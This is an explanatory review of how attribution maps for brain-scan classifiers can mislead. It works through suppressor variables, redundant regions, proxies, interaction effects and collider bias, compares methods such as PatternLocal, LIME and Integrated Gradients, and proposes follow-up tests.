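The transformation assumes that the model is linear and recovers the signal well. Suppose a poorer model uses only the hippocampus, with the weights (1, 0). Its output still contains head size, and the pattern becomes (2, 1)/2, or (1, 0.5). The spared region gets half the hippocampus's score, although the model doesn't use it. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, state that the transformation removes suppressors completely for unregularised linear discriminant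 analysis. Most linear models of brain scans need regularisation, because the data have far more voxels than people. This may be one reason activation patterns matched the VBM reference worse than plain weights did in Wang and colleagues' Alzheimer's study.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested the transformation on 100 artificial data sets of 1,000 small images. The class signal was in the two left corners and a distractor was in the two top corners, so anything highlighted at the top right was a suppressor. LRP, LIME, SHAP and the plain weights all highlighted that corner, and LRP scored it well above the bottom left corner, which contained only signal. The activation pattern did not highlight the top right corner and came close to a perfect score when the signal was strong. The classifiers and data were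 linear, the conditions for which Haufe and colleagues designed the transformation.

### Deep networks

A deep network has no single set of weights to transform, because its gradient changes from scan to scan. A researcher could calculate the covariance of each voxel with the network's output across all participants, but this would miss any voxel whose effect reverses depending on another voxel. PatternNet, an earlier extension to deep networks, estimates a pattern for every unit in the network and passes these patterns back to the input. It did well on the four-corners benchmark, but its maps for single images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images.

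Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, applies the transformation near one scan at a time:

1. Approximate the network around the scan with a linear model, for example with LIME.
2. Weight the training scans by how similar they are to this one.
3. Among the weighted scans, calculate the covariance of each feature with the linear model's output, and divide by the variance of that output plus a small stabilising constant.

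Gjølbye and colleagues test this with a label that depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign, with a suppressor added. The gradient, LIME and KernelSHAP all gave the suppressor a substantial score, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. They also prove that PatternLocal's score for the suppressor is exactly zero if the covariances in the neighbourhood equal those in the whole data set, which holds only for a very wide neighbourhood. In the example with x₁ and x₂, if both follow normal distributions and the similarity weighting is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the result is proportional to (1, −0.5). A narrower neighbourhood brings it closer to the original weights of (1, −1). The choice of width is therefore a trade-off between removing suppressors and describing the individual scan.

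In artificial images of simple shapes, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the two non-linear tasks, although plain edge filters matched or beat it when the shapes moved in smooth noise. The results on brain images were mixed. Gjølbye and colleagues used the artificial lesions of Oliveira and colleagues and a network with more than 90% accuracy. The table gives the relevance mass accuracy (RMA) and how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the largest possible distance. They calculated both measures for the whole map and for only the parts scoring above 0.9.

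| Method | Distance, whole map | RMA, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | RMA, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.03 | 0.102 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.03 | 0.196 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.46 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.07 | 0.171 | 0.20 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.04 | 0.185 | 0.00 |

PatternLocal did worse than an edge filter on the whole map. With the threshold, it had the shortest distance, but Integrated Gradients placed far more of its attribution inside the lesions, although the amount varied greatly between images. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" on both benchmarks. The researchers also tuned each method's settings against the known lesions, which is impossible for a real diagnosis. PatternLocal is promising, but its results don't yet justify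 replacing an established method on brain scans.

### How often suppressors matter

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, tested whether such errors are common when the noise comes from a real brain. They took recordings from 38 electrodes inside the skull of a resting epilepsy patient, divided them into two made-up conditions, and added a signal to some electrodes in one condition. They varied the signal's strength and the number of electrodes with it, then trained two kinds of linear classifier.

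Electrodes without a signal rarely ranked among the ten with the largest weights, especially when the signal was strong and widespread. Summarising the weights by electrode, rather than leaving them as single time points, also brought them closer to the true signal (a cosine similarity of 0.84 instead of 0.66 for one of the classifiers). Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, which is a reason not to treat a region-based analysis as the truth.

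This is good evidence that a large weight usually reflects real signal, but it comes from one patient and two linear models. The false positives in the weights appeared when the signal was weak. Many structural brain differences are small compared with the variation between healthy people, so brain classifiers may be closer to the weak-signal cases. Wilming, Budding and colleagues also say that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields.

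### A region that is affected but adds little

Redundancy produces the opposite mismatch. Suppose the left and right hippocampus both reflect the disease perfectly, so x₁ = x₂ = s. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give the same perfect prediction, so prediction error alone doesn't determine which weights the model learns. A penalty on squared weights favours (0.5, 0.5), since 0.5² + 0.5² is smaller than 1². Without such a penalty, the result may depend on the random starting weights. If the model learns (1, 0), a faithful map shows only the left hippocampus, while a region-based analysis finds both.

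Two regions needn't be identical for this to happen. Let both contain s, but let the noise have a variance of 0.25 in region 1 and 1 in region 2:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with s | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Weight in the best linear model | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Region 2 is nearly as closely related to the disease as region 1, but it gets a quarter of the weight. A map that keeps only the top 1% of voxels could easily leave it out.

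Redundancy also explains how two equally accurate networks from different random starts can have different maps without either map being wrong. Averaging the maps helps, because each region is bright in at least some of them. The activation pattern also helps. For the model with weights (1, 0) and two identical regions, the pattern is (1, 1), which recovers the affected region that the model ignored but no longer shows which region the model used. For a model with one output, the pattern is a regression of each region on the model's prediction, so its agreement with a region-based analysis is weak evidence about what the network uses, as with the correlations in Juglan and colleagues' study.

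### Proxies

A network may also rely on a region because it is easy to measure. The ventricles can stand in for the hippocampus, which is why Siegel and colleagues had to remove such proxies from their benchmark targets. Suppose a disease depends only on hippocampal volume, and ventricle size correlates with that volume at 0.8. The network measures the ventricles almost perfectly, but its measurement of the hippocampus, a small structure with faint borders, correlates with the true volume at only 0.7. If the errors are independent, the best linear model gives the ventricles a weight of 0.59 and the measured hippocampus 0.37, so a faithful map would be brightest in the ventricles.

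A region-based analysis would find both the hippocampus and the ventricles, because ventricle size does differ between the groups. The two analyses would disagree only on which structure ranks first. The mismatch is larger if the software that measures regional volumes outlines the hippocampus better than the network does, because the region-based analysis will then rank the hippocampus first by a wide margin.

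Proxies and suppressors need different responses. A proxy is informative about the diagnosis by itself, and a model that relies on one, such as ventricle size, may fail in people whose ventricles are large for another reason. Clark and colleagues stress that a high score for a suppressor is not a sign of shortcut learning.

### Differences that appear only in combination

Some information isn't in any single region. Suppose two regions can each be large (+1) or small (−1), all four combinations are equally common, and people have the disease when the two regions differ:

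| Region 1 | Region 2 | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Healthy |
| −1 | −1 | Healthy |
| +1 | −1 | Patient |
| −1 | +1 | Patient |

The average size of each region is zero in both groups, so a test of either region alone finds no difference. A network that combines them can still classify every case correctly. Martin and Haufe (2026) use a product of two variables to make the same argument against scoring features one at a time in *cc-Shapley*. Their example works with values of +1 and −1, but with the 0 and 1 that the paper seems to intend, each variable carries some information alone. A brain example might be a disease that makes the hemispheres unequal in size, with either side equally likely to be larger. The researcher can check such a claim by measuring the combination directly, here the absolute difference between left and right, and comparing it between groups in new people.

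A more common case is a set of weak effects that add up. Suppose 25 independent regions each differ between patients and controls by 0.2 standard deviations. With 50 people per group, a test of one region detects the difference only about 17% of the time, without correcting for 25 tests. The sum of the 25 regions differs by one standard deviation, enough for an ideal classifier to be right about 69% of the time. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda saw this in simulations. When the signals were weakest, tests of single electrodes found few of the right ones, but the classifiers' accuracy, though low, could still be significant. Weak effects that add up might also explain why VBM found nothing for some pathologies in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' study. If so, VBM with a larger sample should find the individual regions.

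### Three follow-up tests

To find out which explanation applies, the researcher can train a model on the region alone, retrain the classifier without the region, and test the region's association with the label after adjusting for other regions. The table shows the R² these tests would give in the examples above, with the best possible model and unlimited data. For comparison, the last row shows a case where two independent regions each determine half of the outcome.

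| Region in question | Region alone | Both regions, then without it | Association after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor (x₂) | 0 | 1.00 → 0.50 | Strong |
| Redundant region (region 2) | 0.50 | 0.83 → 0.80 | Weaker than before |
| Proxy (ventricles) | 0.64 | 0.73 → 0.49 | None, if the hippocampus is measured exactly |
| Half of a combination | 0 | 1.00 → 0 | None, unless the test includes the combination |
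| Region with its own effect | 0.50 | 1.00 → 0.50 | Strong |

To test the region alone, the researcher blanks out everything outside it in every scan, using the same mask for everyone, and trains a new network. If the network predicts the diagnosis in new people better than age, sex and scanner do, the region contains information about the diagnosis. Performance at chance level suggests that the region is a suppressor or is informative only in combination with other regions, if the training set is large enough to detect a weak effect. The mask should be tight, because a generous margin around the hippocampus includes part of a ventricle. As with SliceMap's cube, the researcher also needs to compare the result with results from masks of the same size elsewhere.

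**Removal and retraining.** The researcher blanks out only the region and trains the network from scratch. Unlike removal without retraining, this lets the network adapt to the gap and learn to use information from elsewhere in the scan. If accuracy falls, the rest of the scan can't fully replace the region. If accuracy holds, the rest of the scan can replace it, but the region may still be diseased and the original network may still have used it. When regions are suspected of being redundant, the researcher should remove them together. If accuracy survives the loss of either hippocampus but falls when both are missing, they carried the same information. The researcher should train each version from several random starts, because a drop of one percentage point may be smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs.

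**Adjusted association.** This test uses measured volumes and no network:

volume of region = b₀ + b₁ × patient + b₂ × volume of other region + b₃ × age + b₄ × sex + error

If b₁ shrinks to zero when the other region enters the regression, the region may be redundant or a proxy. But if the other region is measured poorly, adjusting for it removes only part of the association. In the ventricle example, adjusting for the hippocampal measurement with a correlation of 0.7 would leave a clear link between the ventricles and the disease, even though the disease depends only on the hippocampus. As the table shows, a proxy then looks exactly like a region with its own effect. A better measurement of the hippocampus, from a sharper scan or from tissue, could distinguish the two.

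Adjusting for hippocampal volume can also create an association between unrelated variables, such as head size and the disease. Among people with the same hippocampal volume, those with larger heads are more likely to be patients, because a healthy person with a large head would normally have a larger hippocampus. This is called collider bias because hippocampal volume is a collider, a variable that both head size and the disease influence.

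Martin and Haufe illustrate it with a blood test for diabetes. Some patients ignore instructions and eat breakfast, and the measured glucose is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Two people might both have a glucose reading of 130. If one skipped breakfast, diabetes is by far the most likely explanation for the high value. If the other ate 100 grams of carbohydrates at breakfast, that alone would bring the expected reading to 125. Among people with the same glucose reading, a big breakfast is therefore evidence against diabetes, so standard Shapley values, which average a variable's contribution over all possible sets of other variables, give breakfast a negative score.

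One remedy, cc-Shapley, calculates what would happen if someone set the other variables to given values, instead of looking at people who happen to have those values. In the breakfast example, breakfast then gets a score of zero. But the calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, and it assumes that the diagram includes every common cause. Nobody has such a diagram for a hundred brain regions that share ageing, genes and a scanner. It is more practical to report each region's association both before and after adjustment, and to treat a region whose association appears only after adjustment as a likely suppressor.

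### Must an important region be related to the label?

A map that highlights a suppressor may be right or wrong, depending on how "important" is defined. Wilming, Budding and colleagues propose that a feature can count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. They treat this condition as necessary but not sufficient, because a model may not use every feature that meets it.

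Their main argument is that anyone shown a highlighted brain region for a neurological disease will take it as a correlate of the disease, or even a cause. Haufe and colleagues (2013) give the hypothetical example of a surgeon who uses a map of classifier weights to decide where to cut, and who could remove the wrong tissue and leave in the tissue that needed removing. People can also wrongly reject a good model. If a blood marker has a different normal level in men and women, a good model will use sex to correct for it, but a doctor who knows that the disease is equally common in both sexes may see sex highlighted and conclude that the model is wrong.

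Haufe and colleagues (2026) add that it isn't clear what "using" a suppressor means. In the hippocampus example, the model's output is s, which is unrelated to head size. A larger head raises x₁ and x₂ equally, so the output stays the same. The model includes x₂ as an input so that its predictions do not depend on head size.

However, an attribution map is supposed to describe the model, and the model depends on x₂. If a new scanner adds 0.5 to x₂ without affecting x₁, every prediction falls by 0.5. A hospital that relied on a map showing only x₁ would not know where to look for the fault. Clark and colleagues note that a model trained to remove a nuisance doesn't necessarily get worse on data without it. This is true if the nuisance disappears from both regions, but if only the measurement of x₂ is missing, the blurring by head size returns. Gjølbye and colleagues accept part of this argument.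 They calculate their patterns from the model's output because using the true label would explain the task instead of the model.

The proposed condition is also hard to apply to real brain data. Applied one region at a time, it excludes both regions of a pair that predicts the diagnosis only in combination, a limit that Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge for non-linear data. Exact independence is also rare. In a sample of tens of thousands, almost any region may show a slight relation to the diagnosis through age or general health, and a suppressor with a correlation of 0.01 would then count as important. The analyst therefore has to choose a minimum effect size.

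The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, for example to drop the rest, and that no single explanation can serve all purposes. Claiming that a disease affects a region does require evidence that the region, or a combination that includes it, is related to the disease. That evidence has to come from measured anatomy, because even a perfectly faithful map can't provide it. But a suppressor in the map is a false positive only for someone looking for diseased tissue. In the example, a researcher should report that the model uses both regions and that the disease affects only the hippocampus.
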